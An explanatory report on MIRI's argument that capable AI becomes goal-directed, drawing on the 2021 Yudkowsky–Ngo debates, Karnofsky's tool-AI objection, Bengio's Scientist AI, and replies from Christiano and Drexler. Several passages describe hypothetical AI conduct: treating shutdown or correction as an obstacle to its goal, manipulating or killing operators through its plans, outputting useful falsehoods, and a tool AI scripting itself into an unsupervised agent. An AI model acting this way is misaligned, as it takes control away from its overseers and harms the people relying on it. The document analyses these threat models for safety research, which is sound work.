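# The MIRI argument that capable AI becomes goal-directed, and what it implies about safe chatbots

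## What the argument claims and who makes it

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, argue that an AI able to do hard enough work will pursue goals, whether or not anyone designed it to. They expect such an AI to steer events towards particular outcomes and find ways around obstacles. If they are right, the good behaviour of present chatbots is weak evidence that much stronger systems will behave well.

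The argument challenges the common intuition that a chatbot, which only takes in messages and produces text, has no goals of its own and can do no harm unless a person acts on what it writes. In the podcast interview *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, Mounk asked Soares, MIRI's president, why such a system would not simply go on predicting text and chatting forever. Soares granted that ChatGPT does feel like "just a thing that answers questions". He then divided the worry into two questions: why an AI would act as if it wanted anything, and why the things it was driven towards would be bad.

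This report covers only whether an AI would act as if it wanted anything, which MIRI also treats separately from whether its goals would be wrong. *The Problem* (2024), MIRI's standing position paper, has one section on why superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task) is "very likely to exhibit goal-oriented behavior" and another on why the goals are likely to be wrong. A reader could accept that strong AI will pursue goals and still expect them to be the goals its developers intended.

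Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its original purpose was to speed up the creation of smarter-than-human AI. Within three years Yudkowsky had decided that getting such an AI to pursue what people intend was a serious problem, which researchers now call alignment, and the institute turned most of its research to solving it. His blog posts of 2006 to 2012, on human reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI, gave rise to LessWrong, the community blog where much of the debate takes place. By MIRI's own account, its leaders grew pessimistic about technical research in 2020 and shifted much of their effort to public communication in 2023. They now call for a halt to all AI development until someone solves alignment.

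Nate Soares worked at Microsoft and Google before joining the field more than a decade ago. He moderated the first of MIRI's 2021 debates and wrote the institute's 2025 book with Yudkowsky.

### From language model to agent

A language model is a very large set of numbers that turns a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. Developers show it huge amounts of writing and, after each prediction, adjust the numbers slightly to make the right token (a word or a fragment of one) more likely. Next-token prediction is only the first thing that training rewards, and Soares told Mounk about two further kinds of training. In one, developers adjust the model towards answers that people rate with a thumbs up. In the other, they set it puzzles, have it write out many lines of reasoning, and reinforce whatever produced the lines that led to a solution.

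The trained model is a chatbot when people use it through a message box. It answers messages, and a person decides what to do with each answer. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, with little human direction between steps. Developers turn a language model into an agent by writing a scaffold, which is ordinary software around the model. Suppose a programmer wants a bug fixed. The scaffold sends the model the request and a list of permitted commands. The model outputs text that names a command, perhaps one that opens a file. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model for the next step. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model outputs a message that the job is done.

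The same model can be used as a chatbot or as an agent, and it only outputs text in both settings. When it is used as an agent, nobody reads each answer and decides whether to act on it. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, date the rise of such agents to 2025, when programmers began using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex to automate software tasks that take hours. So the reassurance that a chatbot "only produces text" depends on a person reviewing that text, and a developer can remove that step without changing the model.

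### What "consequentialism" and "wanting" mean here

The danger, according to Yudkowsky, comes from searching over possible actions and choosing those whose predicted outcomes score highest. He calls this consequentialism, but he does not mean the ethical theory of that name. If f(a) is the outcome a system predicts for an action a, and U gives each outcome a score, the system looks for the action that maximizes U(f(a)). In a chess program, for example, a is a move, f(a) is the resulting position, and U is the program's rating of that position.

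Few things in nature fit the formula exactly, and Yudkowsky warned against treating it as the only real instance of consequentialism. In a September 2021 debate, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, asked him what came closest to consequentialism in humans. Yudkowsky answered that humans manage to get food in different environments, even though each environment requires different movements, so something inside them must in effect be searching for movements that end in food. He added that humans contain only fragments of consequentialism, and that what they do works only insofar as those fragments approximate the real thing.

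Ngo offered the visual cortex as a counterexample, since it does impressive pattern recognition without obviously searching for anything. Yudkowsky agreed, but noted that no animal consists of a visual cortex alone. He also conceded that a cat chasing a mouse may not be searching much at that moment, because it draws on patterns in its brain that past failures have gradually adjusted. He still counted the whole cat as a "baby consequentialist", because those adjustments had all tended towards catching mice.

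The concept is therefore very broad, covering both deliberate planning and habits shaped by success and failure, and this breadth may make it of little use for prediction. Ngo raised a similar doubt within days. According to MIRI's overview of the conversations, he was sceptical that the concept helps much in predicting what very capable AI will do.

Soares prefers to speak of wanting "in the behaviorist sense", a term he explained in a November 2023 post. An AI wants an outcome in this sense if it brings the outcome about from many different starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles. He gives an example that he credits to Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but if one spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might well start talking about its goals, even without knowing how it worked.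 Soares treats this kind of wanting as a matter of degree. A chess program that wins however its opponent plays already shows a little of it, though only within the game.

The two definitions overlap but differ. Yudkowsky infers from the steady arrival of food that a search is going on inside, or went on in the past. Soares refers only to the steady result and makes no claim about what happens inside.

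Neither definition involves consciousness or feelings. In *Learning to Want*, part of the online resources for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares use "wants" to mean only reliable steering, and leave open whether an AI would have human-style desires. Yudkowsky had earlier told Ngo that he used to ask people to imagine a paperclip-maximising AI as a malfunctioning time machine, with no mind at all, whose outputs happen to be the ones that lead to more paperclips. Showing that a machine has no inner life therefore does not answer the argument.

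### The texts

Yudkowsky and Soares developed the argument over seventeen years, largely in reply to people who thought some way of using AI would avoid the problem.

- August 2008: in *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky rejected the idea that an oracle AI, a proposed AI that only answers questions, could do without goals.
- 2012: Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected that the institute had neglected "tool AI", which works out and displays options without acting on them (a LessWrong post, *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, reproduces the passage). Yudkowsky replied that a planning tool has hidden dangers of its own.
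- September 2021 to March 2022: MIRI researchers debated the difficulty of alignment with outside researchers and published the logs.
- November 2023: Soares argued that skill at long-horizon tasks, meaning tasks that need many dependent steps and the repair of plans that go wrong, comes together with wanting.
- September 2025: Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which puts the case to a general audience. Its third chapter and the online resources for it deal with how an AI comes to want things.

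### The 2021 conversations

Yudkowsky faced the most sustained questioning in the 2021 conversations. The participants typed on the chat service Discord and added summaries and comments in shared documents. Rob Bensinger of MIRI posted the logs as *2021 MIRI Conversations*, after fixing typos and confusing sentences and reordering some messages, but changing little else. Ngo and Yudkowsky began the conversations on 5 September. Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, both alignment researchers, later debated Yudkowsky too, and Ajeya Cotra, Carl Shulman, Beth Barnes, Jaan Tallinn and Karnofsky also contributed. The last log, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), came out on 2 March, and an open question session followed.

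In a note attached to the first log, Yudkowsky asked readers not to call any idea his "main" one or any argument his "primary" one, and to report instead what he replied to whom. He explained that different people get stuck at different points, and that what he says depends heavily on where the other person is stuck. The logs therefore show how he answered Ngo's particular doubts, but they are a poor guide to which of his reasons he would rank highest.

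He also framed the debate early on. He expected that once artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) could be scaled up to dangerous levels, only a few groups would have it for at best three months to two years. In that time, somebody would have to use an AGI to stop anyone else from building one that destroys the world. He called an action that large a pivotal act. His stock example was building self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU, the type of chip developers use to train AI. He said he did not plan to do this and had chosen the example to show how much power the task requires.

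Under that framing, a harmless AI must also be strong enough to carry out a pivotal act. Yudkowsky told Ngo that if a rock could save the world, he could supply a very safe rock. Soares, as moderator, suggested that they disagreed about whether a system capable of a pivotal act would by default, without a large alignment effort, be using its outputs to optimise the future. Ngo accepted this as a crux for the act he had in mind, having AI do alignment research faster than humans can. He thought it might also be a crux for some other pivotal acts, but not for all of them and not necessarily for most. He also complained that talk of pivotal acts "builds in doom by default", though he agreed to work within that framing. A reader of the logs who doubts that the world needs a pivotal act can accept much of what Yudkowsky says about very powerful systems and still see plenty of use for weaker, safer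 ones.

Yudkowsky claimed that developers who push present methods towards broader and more useful abilities will probably come upon goal-directed systems before they find any safer kind. When Ngo summarised him as saying that goal-directed reasoning is necessary for certain tasks, he replied that much of his concern was with "what happens first", while AI still resembles present machine learning, and "not about what can be done in principle". He said that his model of intelligence ruled out very little, and that someone with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build a superintelligence that believed two plus two was five. He also thought someone could plausibly build a superhuman prover of formal theorems that was not an agent, and he would have dropped other lines of research to pursue this one if a machine-checkable proof were enough to save the world.

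He also did not expect the danger to come from a larger version of GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that he and Ngo kept discussing. He thought GPT-3 was a mass of memorised shallow patterns, and suspected that systems of a different design would end the world before GPT-3's successors came near superintelligence. He added that he could be wrong about that.

### The three claims

What people call the MIRI argument joins three claims, and they do not all stand or fall together.

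- Writing a plan is nearly as dangerous as carrying it out. If so, keeping a person between the AI and the world buys much less safety than it appears to.
- Skill at long tasks brings goal pursuit with it. If so, developers cannot have an AI that does such work reliably and yet steers towards nothing.
- Mild behaviour in chat says little about what comes later. This depends heavily on the claim about long tasks: if chatbots have seemed to want nothing largely because they were poor at long work, their mildness should fade as they get better at it.

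## Why writing a plan is said to be nearly as dangerous as carrying it out

Yudkowsky argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* that an oracle AI would need goals "in order to decide how to think", although people who propose one usually say it would need none because it would only answer questions. To answer a hard question well, an AI has to choose what information to gather, work out what matters in it, and pick a good response from an enormous number of possible ones. Almost all of those responses would be useless, so anything that reliably finds the good ones is already a powerful search process.

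He thought people miss this because answering a question can feel effortless. A person who glances at a watch and says "7:30" does not notice wanting anything, but the answer depends on their having bought the watch and on having learned, from infancy, to turn their head and look.

Yudkowsky claimed that restricting a superhuman search to answering questions in the way its programmers meant is a large problem in itself, though he did not say that building a safe oracle was impossible. He also asked whether an oracle would consider the consequences of its answers, and whether it would warn people before they acted on an answer and lost something they valued.

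This is a good argument that strong answers require strong search. It doesn't establish whether the search has to aim at anything beyond the answer, and Karnofsky based his objection on that open question.

### Karnofsky's Google Maps

Google Maps compares several routes, scores each by things like distance and traffic, and displays the best. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces a passage in which Karnofsky pointed out that the program has no reason to trick the driver, who can change the settings or ignore the route. He thought a tool and an agent differ by one instruction. Both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given a set of data, but an agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it along with its likely results and the alternatives. If programmers can separate calculating from acting, they can leave the acting out, and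 he saw no reason to expect the resulting program to deceive anyone. He thought people should picture advanced AI this way by default, since practically all existing software could run as a tool.

Yudkowsky replied in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), with contributions from Luke Muehlhauser and Carl Shulman. He objected that the calculating step is harder than it sounds, because no program can score every option on a hard problem. He gave the example of Rubik's Cube. After mathematicians proved that some positions need at least 20 moves, it took another 15 years to produce a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A planner that outdid these researchers would have to do original computer science and write its own code. Its answers would then depend on which solutions its methods happened to reach easily, as well as on what the user wanted.

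The display step has problems too. The full explanation of why the chess program Deep Blue recommends a pawn move is a tree of billions of move sequences. If a planner outputs a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check even that the protein will fold as predicted. Programmers could insist on plans that users understand, but they would then have to define a good explanation. Suppose the planner selects for accurate beliefs, and a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. It might output a message that death is certain and close, which could make the patient despair and die. The prediction would then be true, and the disease would have ended at no cost. If the planner selects for good results regardless of whether the patient's beliefs are accurate, it might output a useful falsehood.

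Yudkowsky allowed that a planning oracle might still be the best design. He also admitted that he had made little progress in saying precisely what people gain by requiring a human to approve each suggestion. The claim that writing a plan is nearly as dangerous as executing it depends on the size of that gain, which he left open in 2012.

### The exchange of 8 September 2021

Nine years later, in the second session between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Ngo raised the question again. He described a system that makes much better plans than any human but, instead of carrying them out, "just writes them down for humans to look at". Yudkowsky asked how the system selected the plans. If a superintelligence designs nanomachines, he said, it makes no obvious difference whether it sends DNA sequences straight to a laboratory or people read them and retype them into an email.

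Ngo guessed that the objection behind this was that trainers who reward plans people approve of may get plans that are good at winning approval rather than good plans. Yudkowsky replied that even if the trainers avoided this problem and got exactly what they asked for, the system would still output plans that steered events to a high-scoring outcome when people followed them. A planner that did not do this would be "nonwet water", because a plan that leads nowhere in particular is useless. He said the consequentialist part is "the work you're trying to do" rather than the system.

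Yudkowsky earlier made this point with the paperclip time machine, a mindless device whose outputs lead to more paperclips. If it is a fact about the world that some output would lead to nanomachines that kill the programmers and leave more paperclips, the device will emit outputs of that kind. The idea came from his unpublished story about a time loop that could persist only if the people who built the time machine were dead, because they would otherwise have closed it. They died, although nothing in the story had planned their deaths.

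The time machine example shows that an output can be deadly without a deadly character behind it, but the example depends on strong assumptions. The machine selects among all possible futures solely by how many paperclips they contain, and it does so through every effect of its output, including effects on whoever reads it. Google Maps is harmless largely because it chooses only among routes and doesn't model drivers' minds. The danger of a written plan therefore depends on how much of the world the planner can model and how freely it can search. Real planners fall somewhere between Google Maps and the time machine.

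Ngo next supposed that the planner is given a hypothetical situation and outputs a plan that would work there. It reasons about consequences without pursuing any in the real world. Yudkowsky accepted that this design was coherent and would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". He warned that training on imaginary cases might not produce a system that cared only about imaginary cases, and that a text that would harm its imaginary readers might also harm real ones. He worried more that people would think such a planner was harmless by nature. If someone gives it the real world as its next hypothetical, it becomes the dangerous planner without any internal change.

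Soares raised an objection he expected from some readers, that describing a plan is still different from executing it. Yudkowsky agreed, but replied that the hypothetical planner is "only one line of outer shell command away" from the frightening version. A shell command is a typed instruction that tells a computer to run something, in this case whatever the planner wrote.

Ngo also suggested training the system to output only short, high-level plans. Yudkowsky said he could easily write a program that printed "Hey Richard, go save the world!", and it would be safe because no hard thinking went into it. But if people could follow a short plan that they could not have found themselves, the system had to understand many complicated things to find it. Yudkowsky thought the danger lay in the thinking this required.

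### One planner in three settings

Suppose a planner takes a description of a power grid and outputs the switching operations that would restore electricity after a storm. An engineer first gives it a description of an invented city. Nobody can carry out the resulting plan, because its substations don't exist, so the engineer can study it for weeks. The remaining risks are that the text might mislead the engineer or that somebody might apply it to a similar real city.

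The engineer then enters the real city's data, and the planner runs the same calculation as before. But the plan now reaches the grid only through the engineer, who has time to think, can refuse, and has some understanding of each step. If step 12 cuts off a hospital, the engineer can remove it. This works less well if the plan has 4,000 steps and rests on a simulation that nobody can follow. The engineer will probably check a sample, or trust the planner because its earlier plans worked, while residents without power press for a decision. The engineer can still refuse, but no longer has good grounds for deciding when to do so.

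Finally, a programmer writes a scaffold that sends each operation to the grid's controls and returns the new meter readings to the planner. The model is unchanged, but the scaffold removes the pause before each step and most of the chances to refuse. It also makes the system more capable. In notes added to the conversation on 12 September, Soares observed that replanning along the way is easier than planning everything in advance, because the system need only handle problems that have begun to arise. The scaffolded planner can therefore succeed where the written plan would have failed.

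A human reader makes some plans much safer and others only slightly safer, depending mostly on whether the plan is easier to check than to find. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, however strange its origin, which helps explain why Yudkowsky was so interested in a superhuman theorem prover. A new protein is nearly the opposite case, because the surest way to check what it does is to make it, which means carrying out the plan.

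### Ngo's 99% and Yudkowsky's 1%

When a system writes a plan for people to follow, some of its effort goes into solving the problem and some could go into manipulating the people. Ngo thought training might limit the manipulation, and asked whether developers could train systems somewhat more capable than humans to spend 99% of their time on the problem and 1% on manipulation. Yudkowsky replied that a system that designs nanomachines and spends 1% of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal. He said the fraction would have to be so small that the system never completed a thought about killing them.

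He also doubted that the machine's effort to produce working designs would be separate from its effort to persuade people, since designs and persuasive words are both just outputs that lead to the goal. When Ngo later summarised him as saying that no training method could separate the two, he replied that he meant the methods people would think of first, in the short time he expected them to have.

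If a system is already looking for ways to kill people, Yudkowsky is surely right that 1% is too much. But Ngo had asked about manipulation, which includes much milder things, and any helpful explanation requires some thought about how the reader will react. The percentage probably matters less than whether training rewards a system for choosing words by what they will make the reader do. Ngo proposed a similar measure, which compares how much extra reward a nanoengineering system would get from modelling people with how much it would get from improving at nanoengineering. Yudkowsky answered that evolution never rewarded humans for nuclear power plants either, which is part of his broader claim that training on narrow tasks can produce general abilities and goals.

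### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest current case for separating understanding from action. The paper, from a group led by Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer at the Université de Montréal, proposes a "Scientist AI" that estimates how likely things are and does not try to bring anything about. It has two parts. The world model generates theories that explain the data, and the inference machine takes a question X and a possible answer Y and outputs the probability of Y.

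The weight of each theory comes from Bayes' rule. If D is the data and T is a theory, then

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × P(T)

A theory gains weight if it makes the data likely, which is the first factor on the right. It loses weight if it is complicated, because P(T) shrinks exponentially with the length of the theory. The probability of an answer is then an average over all the theories, using those weights:

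P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D)

Nothing here corresponds to U, the score for outcomes in Yudkowsky's formula for consequentialism. Each question has one correct probability, so a perfectly trained system cannot choose an answer for its effects.

Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires three things together: intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system), and goal-directedness (preferring one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal). Their design keeps the intelligence, leaves out the goals, and limits the actions to computing probabilities. A forecast could still influence what it predicts, for example by swaying an election, so they would ask the AI for predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no effect, much as Ngo's planner dealt only with imagined situations.

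They acknowledge that real training would only approximate the correct probabilities. A user could also turn the Scientist AI into an agent, they concede, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach a goal, having outside software execute the answers, and feeding in the results, as with Yudkowsky's outer shell command. They propose using the Scientist AI as a guardrail on itself, to block any answer whose estimated probability of harm is too high, and add that technical measures will not be enough without laws and treaties.

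In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a paper by Bengio's team that makes the case mathematically. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues that a system can honestly predict agents and their actions without being an agent itself, provided that the effects of its predictions are never used as a reward in training. The paper acknowledges that its guarantees do not stop anyone from using the predictor as part of an agentic system. *AI Safety* (2026), published in September, describes this as the intended use. A scaffold takes the goal and proposes an action, such as installing a software patch, and the predictor forecasts the consequences.

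The closest answers from MIRI's side predate the proposal. On 5 September 2021 Yudkowsky told Ngo that an AI that did science using only observations it had not influenced might be less dangerous than an active scientist, though more dangerous than a mathematician. But he thought training might still produce an active scientist if that happened to be a simple internal solution. He also thought that inventing experiments is a kind of planning, because it means searching for set-ups with particular consequences.

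Bengio and colleagues disagree on both points. They expect training to remove hidden agendas, because these require extra computation and don't help explain the data, and they think probability estimates are enough for designing experiments. Their 2025 paper is a research plan and doesn't include a trained system that could settle either point.

One objection in Soares's notes, headed "The consequentialism is in the plan, not the cognition", would apply even if the predictor were perfectly honest. A start-up plan that made its founder rich almost every time, whatever competitors did, would need to include ways of noticing trouble and getting back on course, and perhaps superhumanly good methods for finding rivals' psychological weak points. Soares argued that such a plan is scary regardless of its source, and an honest predictor could presumably supply one to a user who asked what would work.

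Still, a written plan is much safer if the predictor is honest and the user asks the right questions and understands the answers. The user can ask what else the plan would do, and no hidden aim will distort the answer. Honesty doesn't protect against a user who wants the harm, and it does little for one who never thinks to ask, which was part of Yudkowsky's worry about oracles in 2008.

### How tools become agents

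Another argument is practical and does not assume that written plans are especially dangerous. People may let a system that writes plans carry them out too, without a human reading them first. This argument has force only if the human reader added some safety, since otherwise removing the reader would not reduce safety.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that users want results more than advice, and that a person in the loop is slow. If a human takes up half of a trading system's decision time, making everything else infinitely fast only doubles its speed. Human checking also becomes less useful as the machines improve. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, according to Branwen, players increasingly won because the opposing human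 made a mistake, even a slip of the mouse.

Branwen adds that agents should be more intelligent as well as more useful, because they can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which experiment to try next. An agent can also choose not to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool if it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. This doesn't show how large the advantage is, and for many jobs a good tool may be enough. In 2012, Karnofsky had already considered the race for power. He argued that a programmer who released an agent to get ahead would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and that the remedy was security measures to stop people from doing so.

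*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 LessWrong post, gives a hypothetical example of how easily a text model could give rise to an agent. A user asks a model with no wants and no memory for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow. It suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it outputs a short script that would query the model for ideas, query it again for code to carry out each idea, and run the code. The model outputs this script just because it is a good answer to the question. The title means that the danger comes from being very good at finding what works, and that agents are one of the things that work.

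In the main version of the story in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, the user reads the script and decides not to run it, which prevents any harm. The post then describes what might happen if the script ran and grew into a swarm of self-improving programs, but it narrates this growth more than it shows that it would happen. One commenter complained that the post presented a high-level intuition as an argument.

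The first half of the story, at least, is now easy to imagine, because the script is a simple scaffold and companies already sell such systems as products. Bengio and colleagues observed early in 2025 that the leading AI companies were focusing on agents that could plan and act across almost any task. Yu (2026), in *Deep Research of Deep Research*, traces a shift in the use of language models from answering questions, to assistants, to general-purpose agents. Karnofsky was right that developers could build capable AI to run as a tool, but they have gone on to turn it into agents.

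Thinking and acting are also being combined in science, the field where Bengio's group most hopes to keep them apart. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, by Rowstron and Chadha (2026) of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder, describes AI reasoning systems joined to automated laboratories. These systems generate hypotheses, design experiments, run them, process the results and start again. Anyone who wants to read a plan before it is carried out has to stop the loop.

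## Why skill at long tasks is said to bring goal pursuit

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to start pursuing goals as it becomes more competent, as a by-product of being trained on hard tasks. They do not expect developers to give an AI dangerous goals on purpose.

### Red cars and blue cars

In a discussion on 8 September 2021, Ngo asked Yudkowsky why training should produce strong general goal-pursuers rather than other systems that would also score well. Yudkowsky replied that some problems are hard because they contain many subproblems. A few overlapping patterns can work together to solve them all, and he thought most search methods would find those patterns before finding a separate trick for each subproblem.

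Suppose a programmer has to move a company's website to a new server. Dozens of things will break, and nobody can list them beforehand. Memorised fixes won't cover every failure. The programmer can fix most of them, including kinds they have never seen, with a general method of working out the cause, guessing at a remedy and testing it.

A method that general also works for other ends. Yudkowsky argued by analogy that nobody can train a system to drive red cars very well and leave it unable to drive blue ones, because the two tasks have too much in common. Developers might manage to make the system refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still be able to. He allowed that someone could in principle build a driver that could not drive blue cars, but thought the first good driver that training found would handle both. He also pointed out that humans have a visual cortex but no car-design cortex,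 and design cars with abilities that evolved for other purposes.

The comparison assumes a good deal, because a car's paint has nothing to do with driving, while people disagree about how much designing proteins has in common with manipulating people. Ngo warned that we tend to lump different abilities together when we don't know how they work. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would assume that any mind could both see and hear. He listed as one of the more plausible miracles that an AI might become able to do nanoengineering through a mass of shallow patterns, without ever learning enough to notice the humans around it.

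Ngo's best evidence at the time was GPT-3, which could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic. Yudkowsky answered that GPT-3 had learned shallow patterns, which lacked the link between understanding and action that deep ones provide. He suggested that shallow learning can be exposed by showing that a system fails on an example slightly outside its training data. He wanted to say that GPT-4 might learn to multiply 27 by 18 and still be unable to find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18, but he admitted that Codex, OpenAI's programming model, had already shown those two abilities to be very close. If even he had trouble placing the boundary between shallow and deep patterns, it is risky to explain a capable model's apparent lack of goals by calling its learning shallow.

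### Staying on target

In his notes of 12 September, Soares compared a plan that works to a laser, in which the photons all travel in step. A bad plan contains steps that undo one another. Someone following it might trade five oranges for two apples, then trade the apples for four oranges, and end up an orange short. He expected that if a language model of that period wrote a detailed plan for saving the world, the plan would be full of such mistakes.

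Soares compared an AI's plan to a beam that has to hit a small, distant target, refocusing when it meets fog and changing direction when it meets a mirror. Shutting the AI down is like scattering the beam, and trying to give the AI a different goal is like putting up a mirror. Developers therefore want a plan that corrects for every kind of interference except their own, which Soares thought was a very unnatural thing to ask for. He granted that the mathematics of consistent choice doesn't determine which goal the AI pursues.

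Two years later Soares wrote MIRI's *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023). He was answering people who said that language models had turned out "not very want-y" and asked when those who had expected agents would change their minds. He replied that the models' lack of wants and their weakness at long tasks were more or less the same fact. A big engineering project runs into one surprise after another, and a system that took up a new target after each surprise would never finish. A system that does finish must keep returning to the same target, which is all he means by wanting in the behaviourist sense. He also claimed, with less argument, that the target need not be the one its developers intended.

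On this view, an attempt to switch the system off is one more obstacle to its goal. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, from the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the reason: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Corrigibility is MIRI's word for an AI's willingness to let its programmers correct it.

The book's third chapter describes wanting as something that develops by degrees, and its supplement, *The Road to Wanting*, gives a series of examples. A thermostat keeps a house between 70°F and 74°F in most weather, but if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater indefinitely. A digger wasp drags a cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in to inspect. While she was inside, the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away, and the wasp dragged it back and inspected again. He reported doing this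 forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three rounds. A beaver can probably try different ways to stop a leak, and look for other twigs if the first ones are rotten, though Yudkowsky and Soares admit they are guessing about beavers.

Each of these can handle more kinds of problems than the one before, because it relies less on fixed rules and more on learning and predicting. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a little planning is useful, because otherwise mice would have kept brains the size of a spider's. This explains well why planning develops gradually, but all the animals in the argument evolved by natural selection, which favors survival as well as skill.

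### An illustration with numbers

The following figures are invented. A job has 100 steps, and at each step there is a 5% chance of an obstacle that ruins the job unless something repairs the damage. A fixed plan with no repairs succeeds with probability

0.95^100 ≈ 0.006, or about 0.6%.

If the system repairs nine obstacles in ten, the chance of ruin at each step falls to 0.5%, and the job succeeds with probability

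0.995^100 ≈ 0.61, or about 61%.

So Soares is right that long tasks need recovery. No plausible amount of care in the original plan would make up for being unable to recover from failed steps, unless the world were much more predictable. But the calculation is the same whether the model makes the repairs, a scaffold reruns the failed steps, or a person steps in. It also doesn't show that the system will care about the job, or about anything else, after the hundredth step. Nor does it settle the most important question for safety, which is whether the system would treat an order to stop as damage to repair or as the end of the job.

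### Targets that change with the prompt

Paul Christiano objected that language models already behave as Soares's post describes. If someone asks a model how to achieve X, it suggests ways around the obstacles, and a scaffold can carry them out. The same model will help with Y if asked, so whoever writes the prompt decides what the system "wants". Arguments about AI risk depend on wants that people cannot easily control or test for, and Christiano thought Soares had switched between these two meanings of "want" without saying so. As a test, Christiano would ask a system for Y and see whether it still steers towards X.

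He did expect more powerful systems to want things, but he connected this with training that rewards a model across many kinds of situations, which might teach it to pursue reward. He saw no special role for the length of the task. He also thought Soares should already have been changing his mind, since models were getting better at longer tasks without showing the relevant wants.

Soares had argued elsewhere that nobody can write out a complete plan for a large and chaotic world, because the number of possible outcomes grows too fast. Even in chess, an oracle cannot list all its moves in advance. People therefore have to keep consulting the planner as events unfold, so the planner itself needs to be safe. Another participant in the discussion didn't see why repeated consultation should change much. They imagined a six-month project in which a person reviews each hour of the AI's work and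 rates how promising it looks. The AI might learn only to choose actions that a reviewer will like, even though the whole project has a long-term goal. They conceded that a system trained this way might perform worse.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo defended Soares by arguing that a language model in a scaffold already wants things to some degree, even if people can read and change what it wants. Whether the wants of later systems will be as easy to read and change is a separate question, he said, and he thought the outlook would be fairly good if they were. This defense supports the title of Soares's post but makes its claim much less alarming, since an AI could then be skilled at long tasks while pursuing goals that its user sets and can change.

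Soares wrote that the link between skill at long tasks and wanting "seems almost tautological". If wanting just means reaching a target despite many obstacles, then any system that finishes a long job full of obstacles wants something by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. The claim has content only if it means that the system keeps steering beyond the job, for example by pursuing the same target after its prompt changes or by resisting interference. A chess program beats almost anyone but does nothing to stop a player from tipping over the board, because its model of the game doesn't include that event.

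Ngo had made a related complaint in the next session of the 2021 debates, when he and Yudkowsky discussed expected utility, the mathematical theory behind much of Yudkowsky's talk of consequentialism. Ngo said that a deep theory should make successful new predictions. Yudkowsky's example was that someone who wants money will look for another way to make it if a regulation blocks the first. Ngo thought this prediction was too easy. Yudkowsky replied that natural selection and humans were the only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, and that one had to reason from them as well as one could. That is reasonable, but two already familiar examples are weak support for a claim about what machine training will find first.

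### Do machines inherit our drives?

Eric Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, objects to any reasoning from animals to AI. He points out that evolution selects whole organisms, and that an organism which fails to preserve itself leaves no descendants, so every ability an animal has developed to serve survival and reproduction. AI developers instead select parameters, designs and training methods for how well they perform tasks, not for whether the system survives. Drexler calls the usual result "responsive agency", meaning that the system applies its intelligence when someone prompts it or gives it a role.

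Drexler also notes that the standard argument for AI "drives", such as self-preservation and gathering resources, applies only to systems that pursue final goals, though people often apply it to anything intelligent. For very large projects, he recommends copying human organisations. Some models would draft plans, others would assess them, people would choose among them, and further models would carry out tasks with limited authority and resources. Revision would be a planned part of the work, so people could correct the system without having to overcome its resistance.

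Drexler's argument is a strong reply to anyone who expects a machine to fear death because animals do. It is weaker against Soares, whose argument doesn't require a survival instinct, only a system that keeps at its task and can work out that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing. Drexler accepts that goal-directed and even self-preserving behaviour can arise from reinforcement learning, from imitating the humans in the training data or from commercial pressure. He calls these risks contingent and thinks better design and regulation can deal with them. He adds that a system trained to win a game has not learned to want to play often, or at all. The risk therefore depends largely on whether developers keep building systems like the ones he recommends when a more independent agent would be quicker and cheaper.

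In *What Does AI Want?*, Maarten Boudry similarly distinguishes the lasting drives of evolved creatures from the narrow, context-bound goals of software. He correctly observes that a language model does nothing until someone prompts it, but we can infer little from this about how an agent behaves halfway through a task.

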